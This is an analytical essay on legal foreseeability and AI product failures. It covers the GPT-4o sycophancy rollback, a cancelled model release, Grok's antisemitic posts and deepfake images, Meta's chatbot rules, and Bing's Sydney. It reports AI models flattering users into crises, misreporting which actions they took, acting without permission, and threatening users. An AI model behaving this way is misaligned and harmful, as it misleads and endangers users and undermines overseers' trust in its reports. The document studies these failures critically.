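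Restrepo, Restrepo and colleagues (2026), in *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices*, argue that invented legal citations are a foreseeable engineering risk rather than a random glitch. They reduce a language model to a single attention head, the component that weighs earlier words when the model picks the next one, and assign a short list of numbers to each of four kinds of content, such as correct legal analysis and fabricated precedent. In their simulated legal brief, the model produces six correct steps and then switches to fabrication at a point they can calculate in advance. They chose the numbers themselves and call the model an intentional simplification, so the calculation cannot show when a commercial chatbot will invent a case. The history they review supports their conclusion better. In *Mata v. Avianca*, lawyers filed a brief that cited six court opinions invented by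 ChatGPT. Lawyers in the early cases often said they had not known a chatbot could do this. Since 2024, professional bodies have told lawyers to learn how the tools fail, which has largely removed that excuse.

Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, have the opposite concern, that an AI system's independence will shield its user and developer because neither could foresee what it would do. In their hypothetical case, a user asks a system for a report on market trends, and it launches other AI agents that copy large amounts of protected material. The concern is persuasive if foreseeability means predicting each step the agents took, but much less so if it means predicting that an agent with web access and an open-ended goal might take material it has no right to. Mukherjee and Chang propose that courts look past the system's autonomy to the choices of the people behind it, and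 treat its safety design as evidence of the care they took.

### The argument from speed, premise by premise

With these standards in place, the critics' reasoning about a fast fix can be written out in full:

1. The company fixed the problem fast.
2. A fast fix was an easy one.
3. An easy fix was available before release.
4. A company with an easy fix available should have known that it was needed.

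The conclusion is that the harm was foreseeable.

Whether the first premise holds depends on when we start counting and whether the fix worked. The hypothetical maker of the image generator acted nine hours after the newspaper's article but three weeks after the researcher's email. The email is better evidence against the company than the nine-hour response, although it shows only what the company knew from the day the email arrived.

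The second premise treats time as a measure of burden, but the two can differ greatly. An engineer can switch off an image feature in minutes, but if the feature brings in $200,000 a day, the company loses that much each day it stays off. For a fix of this kind, the equivalent before release would have been not to launch the feature. The premise is stronger when the fix leaves the rest of the product intact and the company keeps it for months after the publicity has faded. Keeping it shows that the company finds the burden bearable, at least now that it knows what can happen without the fix.

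As for the third premise, the tools usually did exist before release. Any company that hosts a chatbot could have edited the system prompt the day before launch, but it may not have known what to write. Suppose a developer has listed 400 possible hazards, all equally unlikely, and each takes half a day to test and an hour to fix. Testing for them all before launch would take 200 working days. After launch, users find and report the one that matters, and the company fixes it in an hour. That hour is a poor measure of the company's burden before launch, because it leaves out the testing needed to find the hazard.

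Zipursky also argues that foreseeability affects the burden of precautions, as well as the likelihood and severity of harm. In his example, a homeowner argues that the builder could cheaply have made a fireplace more heat-resistant with a special resin. Whether a reasonable architect could have discovered the resin when the house was built is plainly relevant. For AI products, this works against the company when someone had already listed the hazard, because the company no longer has to search for it and the remaining burden is half a day of testing and an hour of repair.

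When a company fixes a problem by rolling back an update, the fact that the remedy existed before release cannot help distinguish a careless release from an unlucky one. The remedy certainly existed, since the older version was running at the time, but this is true of every update, including those that cause no trouble.

The fourth premise is the weakest, and the Court of Appeal's *Roe v Minister of Health* (1954) is a nearly perfect counterexample. On 13 October 1947, two men had minor operations at a hospital in Chesterfield, and both were left paralysed from the waist down. The anaesthetists had been keeping glass ampoules of spinal anaesthetic in phenol, a disinfectant, to prevent infection. Phenol had seeped into the ampoules through cracks too fine to see. A deep dye in the disinfectant would probably have revealed the contamination, and some other hospitals already used one. The anaesthetist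 only had to tell a nurse to add it, which Lord Justice Somervell described as "the speaking of a sentence".

The court found no negligence. Although the remedy was feasible and nearly free, the harm was unforeseeable because competent anaesthetists in 1947 did not know that ampoules could have invisible cracks. A textbook first drew the British profession's attention to the danger in 1951. Lord Justice Denning warned against looking at the 1947 accident "with 1954 spectacles". He was describing hindsight bias, the tendency to judge an event as more predictable once one knows that it happened.

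Somervell even took the ease of the remedy as a sign that the anaesthetist had not foreseen the danger. Using the dye was so little trouble that the anaesthetist would have had every reason to order it if he had thought it might protect his patients. AI companies can make the same argument, though with less force. A doctor gains nothing from colourless disinfectant, but a company may gain users from a chatbot that flatters them or an image generator with few limits. When the harmful behaviour also attracts users, the company may have left an easy remedy unused for that reason, rather than because it did not foresee the harm.

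Hand's formula supports a better version of the premise. Rearranged, it requires a precaution once P is greater than B divided by L. If the possible loss is $5 million, a developer should apply a $5,000 fix once the chance of harm exceeds 0.1%, but a $500,000 fix only once it exceeds 10%. A reasonable developer would therefore act on less suspicion when the fix is cheap or the possible harm is grave enough. In a 1966 case about a ship in Sydney harbour, the Privy Council in London held that a reasonable person guards against even a very small chance of loss when the possible harm is great enough.

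So the fourth premise becomes true if we restate it to say that a company with an easy fix available, and some reason to suspect the hazard, should have applied the fix. But other evidence then has to show that the company had a reason for suspicion, because the speed of the fix only helps a court or a critic judge how little suspicion would have been enough.

### Three invented launches

Three hypothetical products show how badly speed sorts the careful companies from the careless ones.

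The first company sells a photo editor. Before launch, a staff memo warns that customers will use it to make nude images of strangers. Engineers have built a filter to block this, but managers leave it off because it also blocks some swimwear advertising. After a public outcry, the company switches the filter on within two days.

The second company releases a voice assistant. One of its synthetic voices contains a high tone that makes a certain model of hearing aid emit a painful squeal. Nobody in the industry has reported this before. After complaints spread online, the company withdraws the voice within two days.

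A third company offers a companion chatbot. Its own psychologists have predicted that some lonely users will come to depend on it. The chatbot encourages this dependence because its training rewarded long conversations, so new instructions in the system prompt barely reduce the problem. The company retrains the model and releases an effective fix five months after the first newspaper reports.

| | Photo editor | Voice assistant | Companion chatbot |
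|---|---|---|---|
| Did someone foresee the harm? | Yes | No | Yes |
| Was it foreseeable? | Yes | No | Yes |
| Would a reasonable test have found it? | Yes | No | Only a trial lasting months |
| Was a remedy feasible at release? | Yes, the filter | Yes, leaving out one voice | Only delay or a limited release |
| Time from public complaint to effective fix | 2 days | 2 days | 5 months |

The photo editor and the companion chatbot are alike in the rows on foreseeability, and the voice assistant differs from both. Someone who judged by the last row would instead group the photo editor with the voice assistant and think better of the companion chatbot.

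The chatbot's makers may well be right if they argue that they could not have fixed the problem quickly, but that does not explain why they released the product when they did. The burden to weigh against the expected harm is that of waiting or starting with fewer users. If that burden was smaller than the harm the psychologists predicted, the launch was negligent even if no quick fix existed.

The timing of a fix shows little about whether the harm was foreseeable, as a small change to the second case illustrates. Suppose the hearing aid's manufacturer had written to the company a month before launch to describe the problem. The harm would then have been foreseeable and very easy to avoid, but every date from the launch onwards would be the same, with the fix still coming two days after the complaints.

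### How much a fast fix should change the estimate

A fast fix may still be some evidence that the problem was foreseeable. Under Bayes' rule, the standard method for updating a probability in light of evidence, the strength of that evidence depends on how much more often fast fixes follow foreseeable problems than unforeseeable ones. The figures in this example are illustrative, since nobody has measured the real values.

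If 200 failures of AI products led to public complaints and 100 of them were foreseeable, an observer who knew nothing else about one of these failures should put the chance that it was foreseeable at 50%. If companies fixed 90 of the foreseeable failures and 70 of the unforeseeable ones within a week, 90 of the 160 quick fixes, or 56%, would be for foreseeable failures. Learning that a failure was fixed quickly would therefore raise the observer's estimate by six percentage points.

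Now suppose investigators search the companies' records for written warnings from before release. They find warnings in 60 of the foreseeable cases and 5 of the unforeseeable ones. Of the 65 failures with a warning, 60 (92%) were foreseeable.

| What the observer learns | Foreseeable failures (of 100) | Unforeseeable failures (of 100) | Chance that the failure was foreseeable |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company fixed it within a week | 90 | 70 | 56% |
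| The company took longer | 10 | 30 | 25% |
| The records contain a written warning | 60 | 5 | 92% |
| A search finds no warning | 40 | 95 | 30% |

If the two kinds of evidence are independent within each group, a failure with both a warning and a quick fix has a 94% chance of having been foreseeable, barely higher than with the warning alone. For a quick fix to be as informative as a warning, companies would have to fix only 7.5% of unforeseeable failures within a week. That is hard to believe, because companies can change a system prompt in hours, whatever caused the failure.

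A quick fix could also be evidence that a failure was unforeseeable. The example assumes that companies fix foreseeable failures faster, perhaps because someone has already thought about the remedy. But some foreseeable failures are hard to fix, like that of the companion chatbot, which a company released knowing that it had no easy fix. If such cases are common enough to swap the two figures, so that companies fix 70 foreseeable and 90 unforeseeable failures within a week, a quick fix lowers the estimated chance that the failure was foreseeable to 44%. Relying on timing also has a practical danger. In the case shown in the second row of the table, it would make people more lenient towards a company because it had been slow.

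The figure for warnings also depends on how specific the warnings are. Large companies keep long lists of risks, and a line such as "the model may produce harmful content" could be found before almost any failure. If warnings that vague turned up in 40 of the 100 unforeseeable cases, finding one would raise the estimate only to 60%. A warning is strong evidence when it describes the hazard specifically enough for somebody to have acted on it. The results also depend on the starting estimate. If only one failure in ten were foreseeable, a quick fix would raise the chance from 10% to 12.5%, and a specific warning would raise it to 57%.

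### Failures that appear only in wide use

When critics say AI companies should have foreseen a failure, the companies can make a serious argument that some failures emerge only when very large numbers of people use a product. OpenAI made this argument after withdrawing the GPT-4o update, writing that its evaluations would not catch everything and that real-world use helps it spot problems in subtle matters such as changes in tone. It added that people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice far more than they had a year before. Developers use the term "iterative deployment" for releasing a system, watching how people use it and correcting it as they learn.

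Even careful testing can miss a rare failure. If a model misbehaves once in a million conversations, a test of 10,000 conversations has about a 1% chance of producing an example. A service that handles 50 million conversations a day will produce about 50 on its first day. Users also find purposes that no tester had in mind, and some of their habits form only because the product exists. In such cases, a quick fix is what one would hope to see from a company that was watching carefully. Treating every quick fix as an admission of fault would give companies a reason to delay. Courts also have special rules on whether a jury may hear about later repairs.

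But the defence does not cover hazards that somebody has already identified. By OpenAI's own account, staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while before the April update. The Model Spec, the company's written principles for how its models should behave, explicitly discouraged it. Researchers at the company were also studying emotional reliance, though their work was not yet part of the launch process. Wide use may have revealed how strongly this version flattered people, but the company already knew that flattery was a risk, and foreseeability under the rule in *Hughes* depends on the kind of harm.

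In OpenAI's defence, a company can name a hazard without expecting it in a particular update. Most chatbots flatter their users to some degree, and the results of the standard tests and the trial with users had looked good. A reasonable developer might have thought a serious problem quite unlikely. But the way to find out was to test for sycophancy, and reasonable care can include running such a test when it takes little effort. OpenAI later said that the decision to launch was wrong.

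The companies' point about scale can also count against them. *Foreseeability Conventions* describes how mass production and insurance changed the courts' idea of foresight during the twentieth century. A manufacturer with millions of customers can be nearly certain that a rare accident will happen to one of them, without knowing which one, and judges came to expect such firms to foresee more. The developer of a popular chatbot likewise knows before launch that one-in-a-million failures will occur every day. Even if it has no idea what they will be, it can take precautions that work against unknown faults, such as releasing to a small group first, monitoring for trouble and keeping the old version ready.

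Iterative deployment is a more convincing defence for a company that actually released its product in steps. OpenAI's A/B test of the GPT-4o update lacked the measurements to detect flattery, and the company then extended the update to everyone in about a day. It could have learned much of the same from a slower rollout with the right measurements, while exposing fewer people to the flattery.

The defence also weakens with each public failure. The anaesthetist in *Roe* was blameless in 1947, but a colleague who stored ampoules the same way after the 1951 textbook appeared would have had a much weaker excuse. Lawyers who file invented citations can no longer say they had never heard of the problem. OpenAI could at least argue in April 2025 that it had learned from its users how far a chatbot's flattery could go, but a developer that releases a similar model today could hardly argue the same.

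## Chat models: the GPT-4o rollback and other quick reversals

The rollback of OpenAI's April 2025 GPT-4o update is the best-documented quick reversal of a change to a chatbot. OpenAI published a detailed account within days of the rollback. That November, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) published *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* in the New York Times, based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. The two accounts agree on most points but differ on whether anybody had identified the fault before launch.

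### How the update passed its checks

By April 2025, ChatGPT's managers were judging the product partly by how many people returned each day or week. For that month's update, engineers made many versions of GPT-4o with slightly different training recipes, kept the handful that scored best on intelligence and safety tests, and tried those on some users. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, users preferred the answers from one version, which staff called HH, and were more likely to return daily when using it.

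The GPT-4o update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including new ways to use user feedback, ChatGPT's memory and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

Some invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on users' ratings, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the main signal makes up 90% of the total and users' ratings the rest, the honest answer scores 0.77 overall and the flattering one 0.63, so training favours honesty. If the main signal's share falls to 60%, the totals become 0.68 and 0.72, and training favours flattery, even though the honest answer still scores higher on the main signal.

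OpenAI described its explanation as an early assessment. It had also seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence of a broad effect. Staff who examined HH after its withdrawal came to a similar conclusion about feedback, finding that they had given too much weight to the conversations users liked.

The trial with users was unlikely to expose this fault, because it measured nearly the same thing that training had rewarded. People liked the flattery and kept returning, which improved the trial's results. In its first statement, OpenAI conceded that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. The fixed test sets covered maths, coding, personality and general usefulness, but not sycophancy.

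Hands-on testing came closest to catching the problem. A member of Model Behavior, the team in charge of ChatGPT's tone, told the New York Times that the team had said HH felt off. It was too eager to prolong conversations and praised users extravagantly. In OpenAI's milder account, some testers felt the model was "slightly off", some were more concerned about its changed tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing.

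But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the Model Behavior team had set up a Slack channel to discuss this problem. The order of events in the article implies that the channel existed before the launch. If it did, staff had already identified the fault, and OpenAI's account understates what they knew. The dates of the messages would show whether the channel existed before the launch.

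OpenAI launched HH because the users in the trial had liked it. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) thought the biggest mistake was trusting automated tests and user trials over the people who had talked to the model. In the company's defence, it had released only five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, too few to show how often a tester's unease comes before a serious problem. But the managers could have delayed the launch by a few days to find out what felt wrong to the testers, while users kept the version they already had.

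### What the rollback repaired

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. OpenAI expected the change to be subtle and published little about it, although its chief executive, Sam Altman, posted that the update had improved the model's intelligence and personality. Users complained at once. One mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". OpenAI watched feedback and usage over the weekend, changed the system prompt late on Sunday 27 April, and began the rollback on Monday.

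The previous version, which staff called GG, dated from late March and was sycophantic too. Altman publicly blamed "the last couple of" updates. GG had brought gains in maths, science and coding that OpenAI did not want to lose, so the company went back only one version, which removed the flattery HH had added but kept what was already in GG. OpenAI announced that people again had a version with "more balanced behavior", which was true only in comparison with HH.

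The response looks slower if the timeline covers the whole problem. In March, Altman and other leaders received puzzling emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as nobody else had and was explaining the mysteries of the universe. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, said the emails "got it on our radar". Counted from those emails, the first fix took roughly a month or more, not three days. The retrained GPT-5 came out on 7 August, 104 days after HH reached all users.

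Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. HH, the GPT-4o update that OpenAI rolled back, was in general use for only about five days, so it cannot explain why some people stayed under the chatbot's influence for weeks or months.

GPT-5 did not end the problem either. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* still found nearly one sycophantic behaviour per turn when it tested the model in the chat window. The study also compared its October API results for GPT-5 with those of a mid-August benchmark. GPT-5's behaviour had completely reversed, while GPT-4o's was roughly the same, so a fix that passes an outside test one month may fail it two months later.

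### What OpenAI could have known

People at OpenAI had foreseen this kind of harm years earlier. In 2020, the company supplied a language model to Replika, an app for creating AI friends, and many users fell in love with theirs. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, tested the company's technology with questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts, and found that it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance. She told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that training chatbots to keep people coming back was risky, and that some harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". In 2021, a researcher identified sycophantic models as a risk. By the April update, OpenAI's Model Spec also included an instruction to avoid sycophancy.

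A warning counts only if it describes the danger that later caused the harm. Krueger was talking about chatbots that draw people in, not about HH, but the match is close, since HH had won the trial partly because people returned to it more often. OpenAI also had newer evidence from autumn 2024, when its researchers and a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology analysed survey answers from more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and ran a month-long study of 981 people. Those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Heavy use may not have caused those outcomes, since unhappy people may talk to a chatbot more. But the finding was a good reason not to treat extra use as a sign that an update was better for people.

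A test was possible too. Anthropic, a competitor, had developed one for sycophancy in 2022, and OpenAI was still working on its own when it launched HH. Whether a borrowed test would have caught the fault depends on what it measured. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026), a study of how sycophancy emerges in training, uses three tests:

- SycEval measures how often a model abandons a correct answer after the user objects.
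- A test by Perez and colleagues measures how often a model agrees with the user's opinions on philosophy, politics and language technology.
- Elephant measures how far a model goes to protect the user's self-image.

Of the three tests, Elephant comes closest to measuring HH's extravagant praise, and the model might have done fairly well on the other two. But a developer who took the testers' comments seriously would have known which kind of test to write. They could have given the model a few hundred poor business plans and grandiose claims, then compared its answers with those of the version already in service. By August, OpenAI had its own sycophancy test.

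Staff had foreseen this kind of harm, a reasonable developer would have expected it, and a targeted test would probably have found it. Only part of the remedy was feasible in April. OpenAI could easily have held back the update, HH, but the rollback left the flattery that the earlier version, GG, already showed, and reducing that took months of further training.

### Whether behaviour can now stop a launch

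OpenAI's decision in September 2026 not to release GPT-6.1 Astra is the best evidence that it meant its promise to let behaviour problems block a launch. *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety* (Pearl, 2026) relays an explanation from the Wall Street Journal, which had interviewed OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain. The model was less lazy than before, but it was more likely to be dishonest about which actions it had taken and to push ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when this might be unsafe.

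OpenAI cancelled the planned October release. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* quotes the company's explanation that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". With HH, the company had let good results outweigh a worry about behaviour. This time it put the worry first, without waiting for a public outcry.

OpenAI had promised to treat deception, among other problems, as grounds for blocking a release, so it has kept that part of the promise. There is no comparable public case involving flattery. The company does now measure more of the relevant behaviour, and its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, from October 2025, gives baseline results for a new test of emotional reliance. But according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, declared a "Code Orange" that same month because the safer version was not connecting with users. One goal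 was to raise the number of daily users by 5% before the end of the year. The real test of the promise would be whether OpenAI blocks a model that flatters people but raises that number.

### Grok's antisemitic posts, July 2025

xAI withdrew its chatbot from public conversation even faster. Grok answers questions in public on X, Elon Musk's social network. Over the holiday weekend of 4 July 2025, xAI changed Grok's published instructions and told it to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", as Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, reports. At about 11 pm Pacific time on Monday 7 July, the company also updated some of the code that supplies Grok with instructions. Grok then posted antisemitic comments and praised Hitler.

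After 16 hours, xAI stopped the public replies. According to Storyboard18's *Elon Musk’s xAI apologizes after Grok chatbot posts antisemitic, extremist content*, people could still talk to Grok privately. Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s xAI Working to Remove Grok’s ‘Inappropriate’ Posts* (2025) quotes a statement from that evening, in which the company said it was deleting posts and had acted to block hate speech before Grok could publish it. xAI's first fixes were to switch off a feature and, apparently, add a filter.

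The company and its owner then gave three explanations in four days. On 9 July, Musk wrote that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts", which puts much of the blame on people who manipulated it. After investigating, xAI blamed the code update. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* reports that the update had unexpectedly brought back outdated instructions that affected how Grok interpreted users' posts, including one that described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". xAI removed the old code, reorganised the system and published the new system prompt. But on 12 July, in a post that Maginative reproduces, Musk wrote that he had spent several hours trying to solve the problem through the system prompt and had found "too much garbage" in the underlying model. He expected the next model to do better.

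These explanations can all be partly true, since a permissive instruction may bring out something a model learned from its training data. xAI fixed the problem by removing the old instructions if they were the whole cause, but if Musk was right about the underlying model, the company removed a trigger and left the tendency in place. A year later, International Business Times UK (2026) reported that users had exploited another loophole, using the text of their profiles to make Grok post offensive messages about Musk. This may have been a different weakness, but X users could still steer what Grok posted in public.

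The earlier evidence against xAI is mainly its instructions to Grok. The company had deliberately told a chatbot trained partly on X posts to be less cautious about offending people. Hateful replies were a foreseeable kind of harm, even though no one would have predicted the particular posts and xAI may not have expected the outdated instructions to return. In a modest test, xAI could have run the changed system on a sample of real posts, some of them extremist, and had someone read the replies before Grok published any. The test would have had to cover the whole system, because the faulty code was outside the model.

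Grok's problem also lasted only sixteen hours partly because its mistakes were public. Anyone on X could see and share them, so the company learned of the problem almost at once. ChatGPT's conversations are private. In early 2025, OpenAI's investigators were searching them for fraud, foreign influence and child exploitation, but not yet for signs of distress, and OpenAI did not see how widespread the disturbing conversations were.

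### Meta's rules on romantic chat with children, August 2025

Reuters reported on 14 August 2025, in a story carried by Global News, that Meta's internal rules allowed its chatbots to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual". The rules also allowed the chatbots to give false medical information and to help argue that Black people are less intelligent than white people. Reuters had obtained a copy of the rules, a document of more than 200 pages called "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", which set out what staff and contractors should treat as acceptable when building and training the chatbots.

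Meta confirmed that the document was authentic. It had removed the passages about flirting and romantic chat with children within two weeks of receiving questions from Reuters earlier that month, before the public had read about the rules. The fix followed a private complaint from journalists who were about to publish.

Deleting a passage from the guidelines does not change a chatbot already trained to follow them, and Meta announced changes to the product itself only later. According to The Decoder (2025), it updated its chatbots to block romantic conversations and conversations about self-harm with teenagers, and kept minors away from characters such as "Step Mom" and "Russian Girl". A spokesperson, Stephanie Otway, admitted that the earlier guidelines had been inadequate and called the new measures "interim changes".

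Meta had received an outside warning about its chatbots nearly two years before the Reuters story. Senator Edward J. Markey wrote to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, on 27 September 2023, according to a later letter from the senator's office that followed the story. The 2023 letter was about AI chatbots in general, so it is weaker evidence than a memo about this behaviour would be. But further warnings are hardly needed, because Meta's own document shows that somebody at the company had considered romantic conversations between chatbots and children and had written that they were acceptable.

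The document proves only that Meta foresaw the behaviour, and the people who wrote the rules may have thought such conversations harmless. This is a poor defence, because a reasonable developer would expect sexualised attention from a chatbot to risk harming a child. More testing would not have helped, because a tester who compared the chatbot's answers with the rules would have marked a romantic reply to a child as a pass. Willison (2025) wished that AI companies would publish documents of this kind, since they are among the best descriptions of how the systems can be expected to behave. If Meta had done so, outsiders could have objected to the rule allowing romantic replies before any child used a chatbot trained on it.

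### Bing Chat, February 2023

An earlier quick reversal came in February 2023, after Microsoft released a preview of a chatbot for its search engine, Bing, built with OpenAI's technology. In long conversations, the chatbot made threats and told a New York Times columnist, Kevin Roose, that it loved him. On 17 February, ten days after the launch, Microsoft limited conversations to five questions each, which didn't require retraining the model. The limit made the strangest conversations rarer, but it also cut short harmless ones.

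The company had heard similar complaints before. On 23 November 2022, a user in India wrote on Microsoft's support forum that a chatbot named Sydney had told him "you are irrelevant and doomed". Willison (2023) noted that this was a week before ChatGPT came out, and that the chatbot in the post argued with and insulted its user like the new Bing did. Fortune (2023) could not independently confirm that the replies were genuine, but Microsoft told reporters that Sydney was an old codename for a chat feature it had begun testing in India in late 2020, using earlier models. Microsoft limited conversations ten days after the new Bing launched and 86 days after the forum post.

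A post on a support forum does not prove that anyone responsible for the product read it. Semafor's *Early testers reported problems with Microsoft’s rogue chatbot ‘Sydney’* forgave executives for missing a few posts, but argued that they should have known how chatbots tend to behave. The Star (2023) provides stronger evidence that Microsoft knew about the problem. It reported that the company had spent months tuning its models to fix disturbing replies of this kind, some of them dating from November. Microsoft also said that what it learned in India had helped inform its work on the new Bing, so it can't easily claim that complaints from the trial there never reached it.

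Microsoft's best defence is that it thought the tuning had worked. The model had changed since the Indian trials, and engineers may have seen better answers in short tests. If so, the missing check was a set of long conversations with the new version, including some in which the tester argued with it. The November post gave anyone who had read it a reason to run such tests.

After Bing's outbursts, OpenAI's staff discussed how misaligned models might manipulate people. Bing's threats and HH's flattery could both affect users' emotions, though they look like opposite faults. OpenAI had seen the threats two years before it launched HH, but it launched HH without a test for flattery.

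### Missing tests and missing decisions

| Case | Evidence from before the fix | First quick fix | What the company had not done |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 2025 | Staff discussions, the Model Spec, testers' unease | New system prompt, three days after the rollout began | Test for sycophancy, or delay the launch when testers felt uneasy |
| Grok, 2025 | Instructions to be less cautious about giving offence | Public replies switched off, 16 hours after the code update | Test the whole system before letting it post |
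| Meta AI, 2025 | Written permission for romantic chat with children | Passages deleted, within two weeks of Reuters' questions | Decide against the behaviour |
| Bing Chat, 2023 | A forum complaint and months of tuning | Shorter conversations, ten days after launch | Test long conversations, or wait until the tuning had worked |

In every case, the company's first fix was simple enough to make before release, but the reasons it wasn't made differed. xAI seems mainly to have lacked a test. Meta knew what its rules allowed and had approved them, so its failure was in the decision. OpenAI had both problems. It had no measurement of flattery, and when its testers supplied a rough substitute, the company had no rule for how much weight to give their judgement against a successful user trial.

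This difference affects what a company should change afterwards. A new test would probably catch the next Grok update that goes wrong in the same way, but a company with Meta's rules could pass every test it ran and still have the same problem. Even a good test cannot stop a launch if managers decide how much weight to give the results only after seeing them.

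## Image models: Copilot Designer, Gemini and Grok

An image generator can harm people who have never used it, because a user can upload someone else's photograph, ask for a change and get a realistic result in seconds. That person may find out only after strangers have seen the result. Around the new year of 2026, Grok posted millions of sexualised pictures on X, mostly of women, and many were altered photographs of real people. xAI restricted the feature less than two weeks after launching it, but people had been warning about this kind of misuse for months.

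### Warnings before December 2025

xAI released Grok Imagine, a tool for making pictures and short videos, on 4 August 2025. Users could animate a picture in one of four modes, and one of these, "Spicy", allowed nudity. The next day, a reporter at The Verge described how the tool had made topless videos of a famous singer, although the reporter had not asked for nudity.

The Consumer Federation of America's *Urgent request for investigation into xAI’s “Grok Imagine”* (2025), a letter of 14 August, asked US prosecutors and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to investigate. Fourteen other organisations signed it, according to EPIC's *Consumer safety groups are demanding an FTC investigation into Grok’s ‘Spicy’ mode* (2025), a notice from a signatory. Testing on 11 August had shown that users could not apply "Spicy" mode to photographs of real people they uploaded. The groups warned that xAI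 could lift this limit at any moment, which would "unleash a torrent of obviously nonconsensual deepfakes" (realistic fake images of real people). A generator can often draw a celebrity from its training data, but it needs a photograph for almost anyone else, so the limit mainly protected private people.

The letter is good evidence that the harm was foreseeable, because outsiders predicted it from the product's public features more than four months in advance. It is weaker evidence that xAI had been warned, since the groups wrote to officials and not to the company. The December trouble also came through a different tool, but it involved the hazard the groups had described, sexual changes to a real person's photograph. If xAI could keep real photographs out of one feature in August, it could probably have set a similar limit on the next one.

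People inside the companies had also given warnings. *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users*, a February 2026 Washington Post investigation by Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin, drew on documents and interviews with more than half a dozen former employees of X and xAI. Two people told the reporters that X's safety teams had repeatedly warned managers, in meetings and messages, that the AI tools could let users make illegal sexual images of children or celebrities. The article doesn't date these warnings, so a latency can't be measured from them.

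Other evidence in the article has at least rough dates. Someone who worked on Grok's image generator had often seen requests to undress people since spring 2025 and estimated that Grok complied with about 90% of them. At that rate, a tester who made three such requests would have had a 99.9% chance of seeing at least one succeed. In June, an X post about Grok altering photographs of real women in this way drew more than 27 million views.

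For most of 2025, xAI's safety team had two or three people, compared with dozens on similar teams at OpenAI and other rivals. X's safety staff struggled to find out which xAI team to contact. Their filters typically found child abuse material by comparing pictures with a database of known illegal images, which wouldn't include a newly altered photograph. Three senior employees in charge of product safety, AI safety and model behaviour announced in early December that they were leaving. Some of the newspaper's sources were anonymous, and xAI didn't answer its questions.

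xAI had also put the hazard in writing. City of Baltimore's *Mayor and City Council of Baltimore v. X Corp* (2026), a consumer protection lawsuit, cites an xAI use policy in force since 2 January 2025, which banned pornographic depictions of people's likenesses and the sexualisation of children. AI companies commonly have such rules, so the policy alone would be weak evidence that anybody expected this harm from this product. It is much stronger alongside an employee's account of Grok routinely complying with the requests.

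These warnings did not appear in X's formal risk assessments. EU law requires X to assess the risks of its service every year. In *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, Vergnolle (2026) found that none of X's three reports had assessed Grok, although X had built it into the platform. One report rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a low risk. What former staff told the Washington Post suggests that X chose to leave Grok out even though employees knew of the risks.

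### From the edit feature to the block

X introduced a new feature for altering photographs on 29 December 2025, according to The Independent. Users could also tag Grok's public account under someone's post and ask for a change, and Grok would reply in the thread with the altered picture. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026) explains why this made abuse so much easier. Previously, an abuser had to find a suitable tool, obtain a photograph, generate the picture in private and post it somewhere else. On X, one public request replaced all these steps, and other users could see which requests worked and copy them.

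On 31 December, Musk shared a picture that Grok had made of him in a bikini. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026), a New York Times analysis, found that Grok then posted more than 4.4 million images in nine days, compared with 311,762 in the nine days before. The edit feature had existed for only the last two of the earlier nine days, so the fourteenfold rise may be due as much to the feature as to Musk's post.

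Bloomberg's *Grok Sexual Images Draw Rebuke, France Flags Content as Illegal* (2026) reports that by 2 January the French government was accusing Grok of producing "clearly illegal" sexual content. X's safety team first responded officially the next day, after nearly a week of backlash. According to Ars Technica's *X blames users for Grok-generated CSAM; no fixes announced* (2026), it blamed users for requesting illegal images, warned that they could lose their accounts, and announced no change to Grok.

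A slightly earlier post from Grok's account had mentioned "isolated cases" and promised improvements. The City of Baltimore treats this post as an admission by the companies, and Knobloch's *Sexualized deepfakes from Grok possibly calculated* attributes the phrase to X. But the lawsuit's copy of the post ends with its own character count, which suggests that the chatbot wrote it in reply to a user. If so, it is poor evidence of what anyone at xAI knew or had decided.

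The first fix limited image generation on X to paying subscribers. Conger and colleagues date it to 8 January. In *Lawmakers and victims criticize the choice to limit Grok’s AI image generation*, Nolan (2026) dates Grok's announcement to Friday 9 January. The dates may differ because the change took effect overnight. The limit greatly reduced the number of pictures and, in theory, made abusers easier to trace, because subscribers have payment details on file.

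Henry Ajder, an expert on deepfakes, told Nolan that abusers could give false details and that tracing them afterwards did not change the model. Ashley St. Clair, one of the women targeted, said that many of the accounts responsible were already verified. Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026) notes that, despite the limit, anyone could still make pictures without a subscription in the separate Grok app.

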